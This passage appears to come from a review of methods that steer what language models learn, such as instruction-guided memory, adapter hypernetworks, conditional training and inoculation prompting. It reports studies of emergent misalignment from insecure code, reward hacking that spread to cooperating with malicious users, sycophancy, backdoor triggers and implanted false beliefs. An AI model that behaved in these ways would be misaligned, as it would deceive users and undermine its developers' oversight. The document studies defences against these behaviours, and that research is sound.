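The last two columns cover other kinds of instruction. Some instructions were to adopt a document's formatting and ignore its facts. Training used four formats, such as JSON and CSV, and the test used a fifth, XML. The fine-tuned in-context model was perfect on the training formats but almost never adopted XML, so it had apparently learned those particular formats rather than how to pick up a format from a document. GNM adopted XML about two thirds of the time. Other instructions were to learn everything except one category and to answer "Sorry" to questions about that category.

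The note-writing agent ignored unwanted facts better than GNM did, at 84.7 against 77.4, and it needed no training. This makes sense because a fact left out of a note is absent when the model answers, whereas GNM computes its vectors from the whole document, including the unwanted facts. But the notes also lose wanted facts, and writing one took about six times as much computation as writing to GNM's memory. Some of the shortfall in both selectivity scores may come from gaps in the model's original knowledge, since a model that couldn't name the e-Reader's maker before reading a document can't return to the right answer by ignoring it.

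### Remembering some preferences and ignoring others

The second benchmark draws on PersonaMem-v2, a collection of simulated users with stated preferences. In each conversation, a user reveals two to five preferences, each on a different topic, and the instruction names one topic to remember. The model later chooses among four replies to a request, only one of which suits the preference. The test instructions name ten topics that never appeared in training, such as travel and pets.

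On topics to remember, GNM chose the suitable reply 93.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a fine-tuned Llama-3 model with the conversations in context. On topics to ignore, choosing that reply counts as leakage. GNM leaked on 6.1% of questions and the in-context model on 10.5%.

A model could also pick the suitable reply by accident, because anything in memory may slightly affect its choices. To check for this, Bennett and colleagues compared each answer with the one the same model gives with an empty memory. They had already removed questions on which either trained model picked the suitable reply with no memory. On each remaining question, a model that changes its answer can move to three other replies, one of which suits the ignored preference. If the changes are random, about 33.3% of them should land on that reply.

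GNM changed its answer on 18.6% of the questions about ignored topics, and 32.8% of those changes were to the suitable reply, almost exactly the chance rate. The in-context model changed its answer on 17.7% of the questions, but 59.5% of its changes were to the suitable reply, so it was still using preferences that the instruction excluded.

Removing questions discarded 39% of the evaluations. With all evaluations restored, leakage was much higher for both systems, at 24.8% for GNM and 34.4% for the in-context model, but GNM still leaked less. Bennett and colleagues also trained each system six times with different random seeds, and GNM leaked less every time, averaging 5.2% against 8.5% for the in-context model.

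The in-context model did better than GNM on a stricter measure, keeping its original answer on 85.5% of questions about ignored topics over the six seeds, compared with 80.9% for GNM. GNM therefore changed about one in five answers on topics that the instruction told it to leave alone. Random changes are less worrying than leaks when the subject is restaurant recommendations, but random changes to doses would still worry the clinic. When GNM changed an answer, it chose the suitable reply only 27.2% of the time on average, which is below chance. The other replies may just have been more likely choices, but the model may also have learned to avoid a preference it was supposed to ignore, which would mean that the preference still influenced its answers.

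To test longer use, Bennett and colleagues gave GNM a larger store that keeps overwritten vectors and retrieves the ones most relevant to a question. After 300 further conversations, its combined score for remembering and not leaking was about 73, compared with 93.8 for a conversation it had just read. It still scored higher than the other systems they tested after that many conversations.

### Better writing or better reading

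GNM could follow an instruction by storing less of the unwanted material, or by storing everything and learning not to read the unwanted part. To tell these apart, Bennett and colleagues trained another version on the same data with the same random seed, but blocked the gradient from reaching the pass that writes the memory. This version could learn to read its memory better but received no training signal for writing. It lost nearly all of GNM's gains over MemoryLLM on both benchmarks.

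The ablation isn't perfectly clean, because the model uses the same weights for reading and writing, so training in reading could still alter the writing by accident. Bennett and colleagues therefore examined the memories directly. They made 200 documents for each benchmark with one item to learn and one to ignore, and at each layer ℓ they computed

cos( Δ_ℓ , h_ℓ^target − h_ℓ^distractor )

Here Δ_ℓ is the average of the new memory vectors, and the two h vectors represent the wanted and unwanted items. The cosine is positive when the memory leans toward the wanted item. In GNM it was positive from the middle layers onward, but in the version without training in writing it was not significantly different from zero.

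Bennett and colleagues also replaced GNM's layers, one at a time, with the corresponding layers of the version not trained in writing. Swapping any of layers 5 to 14 damaged selectivity but had little effect on accuracy. The bias toward the wanted item appears only after those layers, so they suggest that the earlier layers interpret the instruction and the later ones use the result to select what to store.

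Together these results are good evidence that the instruction changes what GNM writes to memory. They don't show that the unwanted item is absent, because a memory can represent one fact more strongly than another and still contain both. For refusals, something about the excluded category has to remain in memory, or the model couldn't answer "Sorry" to the right questions.

### Less explicit and more complicated instructions

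The main tests used explicit instructions, such as to remember only food preferences. People seldom talk like that, so Bennett and colleagues also wrote 30 remarks in which the user gives only a reason for sharing, such as wanting better holiday suggestions. On these remarks, and without retraining, GNM's accuracy on preferences fell from 93.6% to 84.3%, and its leakage doubled to 12.5%. The in-context model's leakage rose to 29.4%.

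In another test, an ordinary Llama-3 model read the conversation, including the user's remark, and wrote an explicit instruction for GNM. This brought accuracy back to 92.7%, close to the 94.8% that GNM reached with human-written instructions in the same test. But Llama-3's prompt had to specify what a good learning instruction looks like. With a more general prompt, Llama-3 tended to write instructions to remember everything.

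GNM did worse when instructions were combined. Bennett and colleagues asked it to learn one category of facts, refuse questions about another and ignore the rest, a combination it had not been trained on. It learned every fact it was told to learn, but its selectivity was only 51.1, though this was still far better than the fine-tuned in-context model's 4.0.

All of these tasks are artificial and much tidier than a nurse's old phone call. Each fact is on its own line and belongs to one category, and each preference has its own turn in the conversation. The benchmarks also cover only facts, formats, refusals and preferences. GNM's main weights don't change when it reads a document, so whatever it learns has to fit into the memory vectors. It is unclear whether a skill like judging when to call a surgeon would fit.

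### Adapters made from text

A related line of work does change the weights that a model uses, by adding an adapter that another network has written. The other network is a *hypernetwork*, meaning that its output is a set of weights. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had already tried this with an earlier kind of adapter. In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues trained a hypernetwork H to turn a description of a task into a LoRA adapter in a single pass:

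θ′ = θ + H(I)

One way to train H is to have it reproduce existing adapters. Charakorn and colleagues did this with nine adapters, including one for the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, and the reproductions performed as well as the originals. The other way is to train H on examples of many tasks, so that its adapters improve the model's answers. H can then produce useful adapters from descriptions of new tasks, and Charakorn and colleagues found that these adapters improved as the number of training tasks grew.

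The adapter remains after the description is gone, and a different description gives a different adapter. But Text-to-LoRA receives no document (the formula has no D), so it can't select one lesson from a document and leave out another. The adapter depends only on the description and on what the hypernetwork learned from earlier tasks.

Several later papers keep this arrangement but use a different kind of text. *Parametric Skills* (2026) and *LatentSkill* (2026) turn written descriptions of skills into adapters for AI agents. *vSFT* (2026) uses a supervisor's verbal feedback, so that an agent can update its weights repeatedly while it works.

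Other successors take a document as input instead of an instruction. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues trained a hypernetwork H to do the work of context distillation in one pass. The teacher again has the document c in its context, but the student's weights are now θ + H(c), and training adjusts only H. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the student reached 82.5% of the model's score with the passage in its context, and generating the adapter H(c) took less than a second. In a simpler test, the model had to recall a number hidden in a long text. Its recall was nearly perfect for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although its context window holds only about 8,000 and the training texts had at most 256.

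Doc-to-LoRA is designed to preserve whatever the document would have contributed in context. *SHINE* (2026), a similar method, aims to keep even more of the document, because the model is trained partly to reproduce the original text from the adapter.

If a user put a learning instruction at the top of a document and gave both to Doc-to-LoRA, the resulting adapter would probably still repeat facts it was told to ignore, because it is trained to imitate a teacher model. With the whole text in context, Qwen3-14B repeated nearly all the facts it should have ignored, so it would be a poor teacher for this task. GNM avoids this problem because Bennett and colleagues worked out the right answers from the instruction rather than taking them from a model.

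*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) uses ordinary training steps instead of a hypernetwork. It prepares a model's weights so that one step of gradient descent on a text has roughly the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. After a step on "Bob works at Best Buy", for example, the model should be able to say that Bob works at an electronics store. The target is again the model's own behaviour with the text in context, so this method would have the same difficulty with instructions to ignore something. But it does show that a model's starting weights affect how much it learns from a gradient step.

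### Do models learn this from ordinary fine-tuning?

The starting weights can become sensitive to markers of reliability even when the training isn't designed for that. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases. The data included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that marks the source and "xyz" is the alias.

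The two tags were random strings, so the model couldn't have known anything about them from pre-training. In the first stage, the data also contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the person named in definitions with the reliable tag, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, then "xyz" was a queen, but they never fitted the person named in definitions with the unreliable tag. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag.

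The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the person's name. The second stage did not reward this difference, since the loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags. The update rule was still gradient descent, but the first stage had changed the weights so that the same kind of step had a different effect depending on the tag, which made the tag a crude learning instruction.

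The model could rely on the tag even when other evidence contradicted it. In another experiment, each tag correctly indicated reliability for only 95% of the people. The model took in false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, although it had also trained on questions whose answers contradicted these tags.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think gradients are part of the explanation. After the first stage, the gradients for a definition and for questions about the same alias were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, so training on that definition also improved the answers. Another possibility is that the model stores every definition with its tag and checks the tag when it answers. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. In the standard setup, the classifier couldn't tell which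 tag an alias had had, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in two models that had no pre-training on language, a small language model and an image classifier. But it depended on details that a user would be unlikely to consider. It generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and it weakened as the model processed more examples per training step. In one test, the model took in definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. They also acknowledge that they used only toy data sets.

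Random strings are not natural language, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran one small test with the words "is" and "is not" as tags, and without the first stage. The model learned the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when tested on who the alias referred to, but not when tested on facts such as the country where the person had lived.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers an explanation for the original result. A model that sees answers agree with one source and contradict another can infer that the first is reliable, because that would explain the answers, even though this isn't stated in any single example. If this explanation is right, the model needs evidence that a marker matters, and a plain statement might not be enough.

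*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested full-sentence disclaimers by training models on synthetic documents that asserted false facts. Every document began with a disclaimer saying that the document was meant to make the model believe something false. The disclaimers reduced belief in egregious falsehoods. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, and the models still came to believe much of what the documents asserted. Yet when asked directly whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily noticed the disclaimer and recognised that the document was false. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or they understood that the content was false and absorbed it anyway.

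The disclaimer was far clearer than a random tag, but the models had not been trained to let it affect what they learned. By contrast, Pythia's training data included many definitions that had the unreliable tag and were useless for answering questions, and GNM's loss rose whenever it gave an answer that it should have ignored.

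## Can an instruction in the training prompts prevent an unwanted lesson?

In *Believe It or Not*, the models absorbed much of a document's content even though disclaimers stated that it was false. *Inoculation prompting* instead adds a request for the behaviour that the developers don't want to the training prompts. If the data consist of programs that cheat on their tests, each training prompt asks for a program that cheats. The developers drop the request when they put the model to use, and the model then cheats less than one trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts.

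The method has precedents in work on labelling bad text, and in a control experiment with insecure code.

### Labels in place of deletions

Text from the internet includes insults, private addresses and sloppy code, and a model trained to predict that text learns to produce them. Developers can delete the worst passages, but the model then has less to learn from and may get worse at recognising insults.

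*Conditional training* keeps the passages and labels them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score every sentence in a pre-training set for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of this text. When generating text, they began each output with the "good" marker. The average toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Adding the markers only during later fine-tuning worked much less well.

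Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, labelled training samples with English sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled most of the clearly toxic samples and most of the clearly harmless ones, and left about 65% of the data unlabelled. They then measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. When each test prompt began with the non-toxic label, the rate was about 61% lower for models trained on the labelled data than for an ordinary model. Replacing the toxic training samples with harmless ones lowered the rate by only 17%. But the models trained with labels lost most of their advantage when the test prompts didn't include the label.

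Conditional training therefore mostly prepares a model for output control. It teaches the model what a label means, and someone then has to supply the label every time. The training also needs a classifier that can judge each example.

### Insecure code for a class

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can teach a model broadly harmful behaviour, which is called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to requests for Python code. The code had security flaws that nobody had asked for, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

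The cause could have been the insecure code itself, or the assistant's apparent betrayal of its users. To help separate these, Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment that kept the insecure answers but changed the prompts, so that users asked for insecure code and gave an educational reason, such as teaching a class. They found no emergent misalignment in the resulting models, although Dubiński and colleagues later found some when they used prompts that resembled the training prompts.

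*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that the models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original prompts. So changing only the prompts had largely removed the broad lesson but left the narrow one.

### How inoculation prompting works

Tan and colleagues turned this effect into a general method, and so, at about the same time, did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. (When the second team learned of the overlap, Tan suggested the shared name.)

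Write the training set as pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the answer that the model should imitate. The developer writes a request for the unwanted behaviour and adds it to each prompt x, which turns it into x′. Fine-tuning then lowers the usual loss on the new pairs (x′, y):

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x′)

The answers stay the same, including their flaws. When the model is used, the developer supplies x without the request, and the model draws its answer from p_θ′(y | x).

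In the clinic's transcripts, x might be a patient's report of a fever, and y the nurse's reply, which gives an outdated dose and transfers the patient to the surgeon. The doctors could add "Recommend doses from the old protocol" to every training prompt. They would hope that the model learns when to transfer patients whatever the prompt, but gives the old doses only when asked. The historian could use the same transcripts and inoculate against the transfers instead. The two research teams tested the method on habits, styles and shortcuts, but not on facts such as doses.

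Context distillation is the reverse of inoculation prompting. In context distillation, the teacher writes answers with an instruction in its prompt and the student trains on them without it, so the student learns to behave that way without the instruction. In inoculation prompting, somebody writes the answers without the request, which is then added for training, so the behaviour stays tied to the request. The model in *P^2O* came to depend on a helper prompt that stayed in its training input. This was a failure for that project, but inoculation prompting produces the same dependence on purpose. The leading explanation is that a model has less to learn from examples of a behaviour it has already been asked for.

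Training still uses ordinary gradient descent, and the request affects the updates only by changing the model's predictions of y. A developer therefore needs no new loss, extra data or access to the model's internals, and can use the method through a company's public fine-tuning service, as Tan and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

### Capitals without Spanish

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on simple maths problems, with the correct solutions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never answered unrelated questions in Spanish, but it still often used capitals. When the training prompts included a request for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and used almost no capitals.

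No example in the data showed English in capitals, so the model learned a combination it had never seen. The two training runs used identical answers and differed only in their requests, and the resulting models differed in the way the requests would suggest. In this respect the request works as a learning instruction should, even though its wording is the opposite of what the developer means.

Inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn capitals, for reasons that Tan and colleagues could not identify. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, the result depended on the prompt given after training. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the model inoculated against Spanish gave 35% of its answers in capitalised English. Adding "Be concise" raised this to 75%.

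In another data set, half of the solutions were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the request for Spanish to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered in French. When they instead added a request for French to the French examples, it reliably answered in Spanish. This version requires someone to sort the examples first, much as conditional training does.

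### One request against three kinds of misalignment

Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three data sets. One was the insecure code, and another contained answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded. The third was a new collection of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant might say it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, but models trained on them also became misaligned to some degree.

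A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the misalignment from all three data sets. It also worked in two other models. The inoculated models still gave misaligned answers, but very rarely. They did about as well on tests of knowledge and reasoning as models fine-tuned without the instruction.

The models also kept writing insecure code, exploiting the graders of low-stakes tasks and expressing odd tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the request described malice rather than any of those habits. The result is impressive if the aim is to keep a narrow lesson from spreading, but it wouldn't help a developer who wanted secure code.

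The researchers' most surprising experiment tested a defence against a *backdoor*, a behaviour that an attacker hides in training data and that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger string in its prompt, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. A model trained on this mixture became misaligned only when a prompt contained the trigger.

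The plain request for a malicious assistant didn't help much here, but a request for an assistant that is malicious only when the prompt contains an unusual token largely disabled the trigger. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples contain it, because they add the same request to every example. But someone has to suspect that there is a backdoor and guess roughly how it works.

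### Useful skills from flawed data

Developers often have data that teach a useful skill in a flawed way. Wichers and colleagues therefore tested whether a model inoculated against the flaw could still learn the skill. They used four kinds of data and compared requests that described the flaw with requests that were off target or only slightly different.

| Skill to learn | Flaw in the training data | Request that reduced the flaw | Instruction that did much worse |
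|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Every answer works only for the test shown in the prompt | Write code that works only on the given test | Do not write any code in C# |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment | Reviews in the shoe size category have higher sentiment |
| Finding greatest common divisors | The user is always right, and the assistant always agrees | Behave as if the above solution is correct | Respond as if the above solution is correct |
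| Arguing persuasively | The replies are also abusive | Write a very mean and disrespectful response | Write a response that will trigger a moderation system |

In the coding experiment, if the visible test expected the output 12, the training answer was a function that just returned 12. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open base model, only on such answers. They counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Even so, with two of the four requests they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. The model probably learned syntax and the habit of following instructions from the cheating answers, which are still valid Python.

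All four requests worked better than the simpler precaution of training with ordinary prompts and then asking for a general solution when using the model. When half of the training answers were honest, all four produced a model that wrote better code than the original. Mixtral, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved slightly with each request.

The restaurant reviews contained a spurious correlation. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 out of 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The test set reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. With the best instruction, Llama 3 8B recovered most of the accuracy it had lost because of the pattern. Instructions worked better when they specified which reviews the pattern applied to, and when they stated the pattern as a fact instead of ordering the model to rate such reviews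 highly.

In the experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, each of the 1,000 training prompts contained a user's correct answer to a maths problem. The assistant praised the answer and then worked through the problem. A small model, Gemma 2B, learned to endorse wrong answers as well. Most instructions saying that the user was correct reduced this tendency, but slightly lowered accuracy on the same kind of maths.

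Wichers and colleagues also tried training prompts that asked for praise. The resulting models praised users less, but most of them endorsed wrong answers as often as before or more often, even though praise and agreement went together in every training example. This is good evidence that the content of a request matters. It also shows how easily a developer could inoculate against the wrong thing, since anyone who read those examples might have thought the gushing tone was the problem.

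The fourth experiment trained the model on 24,000 replies, selected for being both persuasive and toxic, from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views. Four of the five requests for abuse resulted in a lower harassment score than the simpler precaution did, and stronger wording worked better. The successful requests also made the model's replies slightly more persuasive according to another model that graded them, though the grader may just have rated polite arguments higher.

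### Choosing the words

Testing every candidate instruction in a separate training run would be expensive. Wichers and colleagues instead propose giving each candidate to the model before training and choosing the one that best elicits the unwanted behaviour. They checked this method by comparing how strongly each instruction elicited the behaviour with how well it kept the model from learning that behaviour when used in training.

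The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the abusive replies and 0.57 for both sycophancy and Mixtral's coding. A correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation, so in those cases the shortcut is better at rejecting bad candidates than at finding the best one. In the sycophancy experiment, the instructions that elicited no extra sycophancy beforehand all failed, but three that elicited a lot of it still worked poorly as inoculations.

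The shortcut failed in the main coding experiment, where none of the requests made Qwen2-7B cheat before fine-tuning. Qwen2-7B is a base model, with no training in following instructions, and Wichers and colleagues think it didn't follow the requests. Yet the same requests worked once they were in the training prompts. The model may have learned to follow them during fine-tuning, since every training example paired an instruction with an answer that obeyed it. A test before training can therefore miss a good request. An example of a cheating solution, placed in the prompt instead of a request, was among the best inoculations for Qwen2-7B. It also worked for Mixtral, even though it had elicited no cheating from that model before training.

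Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well an instruction works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" mean nearly the same thing to a person, but the second was far less effective against sycophancy. Tan and colleagues found a smaller difference with insecure code. Requests that mentioned malice prevented nearly all the misalignment, while requests that mentioned only being evil prevented somewhat less.

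The wording matters, however. Tan and colleagues compared a request that described subtle errors in the code with a placebo of almost the same form that didn't mention errors. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. Effective requests can still be simple. In a later research note, *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, one of the method's inventors expresses surprise at how simple the successful prompts were.

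### Where the method falls short

A developer can request only a behaviour that someone has noticed. The near-scope prompts in C3PO have the same limit. The backdoor experiment suggests that a vague description is sometimes enough, but even that description specified an unusual token. Some behaviours are also too subtle for anyone to measure how well a request elicits them, which makes it difficult to choose a request.

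*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the written instruction with an adapter that makes the model show the unwanted trait during training. The basic version strongly suppressed that trait but preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Someone still has to know what the unwanted trait is to train the adapter.

Real data sets usually contain many good examples, and a request for cheating makes little sense when the solution that follows is honest. Wichers and colleagues added such requests to data without the flaws and found no significant loss in the skills they were trying to teach. But the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general, possibly because so many of its training answers ignored the request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes leaving ordinary prompts on examples known to be clean and adding the request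 only to the rest, to preserve more of the wanted traits. This also gives the model some direct evidence of how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted behaviour.

More training may weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments on coding and abusive replies. They suspect that long training with the same instruction overrides the model's original understanding of it, and suggest mixing in other data to preserve its ability to follow instructions. Their coding runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps. If the effect is real, it would matter most in commercial training, which is far longer.

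Training a model to cheat on request could also make it more likely to comply with such requests later. This happened in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-7B cheated more when told to than the same model trained without inoculation, and it complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to code. The model that rated restaurants relied more on ambiance when told to. The others showed no increase, and the one trained on abusive replies wrote less abusive text even when asked for it. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

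### When the model writes its own training answers

In all these experiments, the training answers existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so if every prompt asks for cheating, it will tend to cheat more often. The reward will then strengthen whichever cheats succeed.

*Recontextualization*, a method from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), uses one prompt for writing and another for learning. Wichers and colleagues outline the procedure. The model receives an ordinary prompt x and writes an answer y. The training step then treats y as an answer to x′, the prompt with the request. With R(y) for the reward, the two steps are

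y ~ p_θ(y | x), and then θ ← θ + η R(y) ∇ log p_θ(y | x′)

The ordinary prompt doesn't encourage cheating, but if the model cheats anyway and earns a reward, the update strengthens cheating mainly as a response to a request for it. Tan and colleagues report that Azarbal's team found this method effective against *specification gaming*, a broader term for meeting a task's literal requirements while missing its purpose. They also cite a separate case study in which Azarbal and two co-authors found that removing explanatory context from training prompts increased reward hacking. This fits the same pattern, because the model then learns to reward hack in response to ordinary prompts.

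A more demanding test came from Anthropic in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding, for example by cooperating with malicious users, so reward hacking had caused emergent misalignment. According to the summary of this result in *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, inoculation prompts could prevent the wider misalignment.

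A training prompt that permits reward hacking is meant to keep a narrow bad habit from affecting the rest of the model's conduct, as in the classroom experiment. It won't stop the model from hacking during training, so the developer still has to fix the faulty tests or accept a model that exploits them.

Dubiński and colleagues, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues, report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training, in the stage where a program checks the model's answers and supplies the reward. The technique has therefore moved from toy data sets to training commercial models within about a year of its introduction.

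In attempts to repeat the production experiment with open models, the models usually learned to cheat, but broad misalignment appeared in only some runs. It hardly appeared at all in one project that used a more varied set of cheats and no documents to teach them beforehand. Inoculation is hard to evaluate when there is so little misalignment to prevent. In one set of runs, average misalignment was highest with a prompt that invited cheating, but the rates were low and the uncertainty was large.

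The project with varied cheats also tried the reverse of inoculation, using training prompts that strictly forbade cheating while the reward still favoured it. If the prompt determines what a model learns from its own cheating, cheating under these prompts should have taught the model to defy its instructions, and perhaps made it more broadly misaligned. The cheating decreased for a while and then returned, and the model's behaviour on the misalignment tests barely changed.

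## Why does asking for a behaviour in training suppress it later, and how completely?

Prompts that forbade cheating had almost no effect on what the model learned from cheating. They should have had a large effect if a model treats its training prompt as an explanation of its training answers, so it's unclear what the request in inoculation prompting does. The model may learn less of the unwanted behaviour because the request already accounts for it, or it may learn the behaviour but associate it with the request. A test with ordinary prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, since the behaviour is missing either way.

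### The surprise account

Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that a model learns less of a behaviour when the training prompt asks for it. Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the data. A model that has just been told to speak Spanish already predicts a Spanish answer, so training on that answer does little to increase its tendency to speak Spanish.

For illustration, suppose a model answers maths questions in Spanish with probability 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.95 when the prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish". The loss on a Spanish answer is −ln 0.01 = 4.61 without the request and −ln 0.95 = 0.05 with it.

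To see how hard training pushes, treat the language as a choice between two options that depends on one number z, the *logit*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and so dL/dz = −(1 − p)

A step of gradient descent raises z in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99 without the request for Spanish and 0.05 with it. If the training answers are also in capitals, which the model uses with probability 0.02 under either prompt, the corresponding factor for capitals is 0.98 in both cases. Training with the request therefore teaches capitals at full strength, but teaches Spanish only about a twentieth as strongly as training without it.

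The difference adds up over a training run. If training continues until the probability of Spanish is 0.99, z has to rise by 9.2 without the request but by only 1.7 with it. Even if all of that 1.7 carried over to ordinary prompts, the probability of Spanish there would rise only from 0.01 to 0.05.

Unlike the model in this example, a real model has no separate number for Spanish. Language and letter case depend on the same weights, so training that changes one can change the other, and a request for one trait may also bring out another. The example also assumes that a change learned with the request in the prompt carries over to prompts without it. Gradient descent could instead strengthen Spanish only where the request is present. The training loss would fall just as far, because every training prompt contains the request.

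Tan and colleagues extend the account to emergent misalignment. They suggest that a model trained on insecure code perceives malicious intent in the answers and shifts its general character to match. The training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" already explains that intent, so there is less reason for the model's general character to shift.

### Tests with prompts, curves and invented people

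Adding unfamiliar text to the training prompts, so that they differ from the test prompts, is not enough to produce the same effect. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a meaningless string as the system prompt, the model still developed emergent misalignment. Their placebo request failed too, and the unrelated instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried suppressed the unwanted behaviour much less than requests for it did.

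The connection between a prompt and the behaviour it suppresses isn't always one of meaning, though. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write roughly 30,000 lists of random numbers. A model fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, compared with about 10% before. This transfer of a trait through unrelated data is known as *subliminal learning*. Training prompts that mentioned loving owls prevented the increase. A prompt about hating owls also prevented it, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to give the word "owl" more prominence. If so, the surprise account may hold at the level of which words a prompt makes likely, and choosing requests by their meaning will sometimes lead to bad choices.

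The same team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Spanish answers in capitals and, during training, regularly tested it with neutral prompts on ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the probability of answers like "WATER" soon rose to near certainty, while that of answers like "Agua" levelled off early. When the training prompts asked for capitals, the pattern reversed. So the requested trait never became established under neutral prompts, as the surprise account predicts. But because the tests used only neutral prompts, the results would look the same if the model were learning to use Spanish only when asked.

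In the most direct test, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it further on German answers alone, with one of three system prompts, and checked which language it answered in when prompted as Bob.

| System prompt during the German training | Language as Bob afterwards |
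|---|---|
| You are a helpful assistant. | German |
| You always speak German. | Spanish |
| You are Alice. | Spanish |
| You are Alice, with the first stage left out | German |

The prompt "You are Alice" doesn't mention German, and it worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned to expect German from Alice. This is good evidence that expectation matters. But the model may still have learned to tie the new German answers to Alice. The first stage also trained it to choose its language based on the name in the system prompt, which would make that link easy to learn.

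In a second version, Alice wrote in capitals and Bob in Spanish, and the later training used Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked much less well than a direct request for capitals. With "You are Alice", the log probability of Spanish answers without capitals under a neutral prompt levelled off at around −5, a probability below 1%. The model had learned both associations, so the surprise account doesn't obviously explain why only one of them worked well.

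### How much should a request help?

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let T(M, C) measure how strongly a model M shows some trait in a context C. M₀ is the model before training and M_s is the model after training with a request s. C₀ is the ordinary context and C_s is the context with the request. T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward. If training brings the model up to T* in the context where it trains, then

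T(M_s, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k ( T* − T(M₀, C_s) )

The left side is how much the trait has grown under ordinary prompts. The bracket on the right is how much training increased the trait beyond what the request alone produced, and k is the share of that increase that carries over to ordinary prompts.

In another invented case, flattery is scored from 0 to 100. The training answers score 80, and the untrained model scores 10 by default and 60 on request. If k is 1, training with the request raises the default score by 20, to 30. If a stronger request already brings the untrained model's score to 80, training leaves the default at 10, and if the request brings it to 95, training should push the default below 10. By the same formula, requests that bring out a *wanted* trait are best avoided, because training would then add less of that trait.

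Wichers and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 mini, with training answers that each showed two traits. When the answers were playful and brief and the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost no brevity but nearly as much playfulness as in ordinary training. When the answers were empathetic and playful and the prompts asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful replies also tend to be warm, so the request had already brought out some of the empathy. This problem could be common, because the good and bad features of real data often go together.

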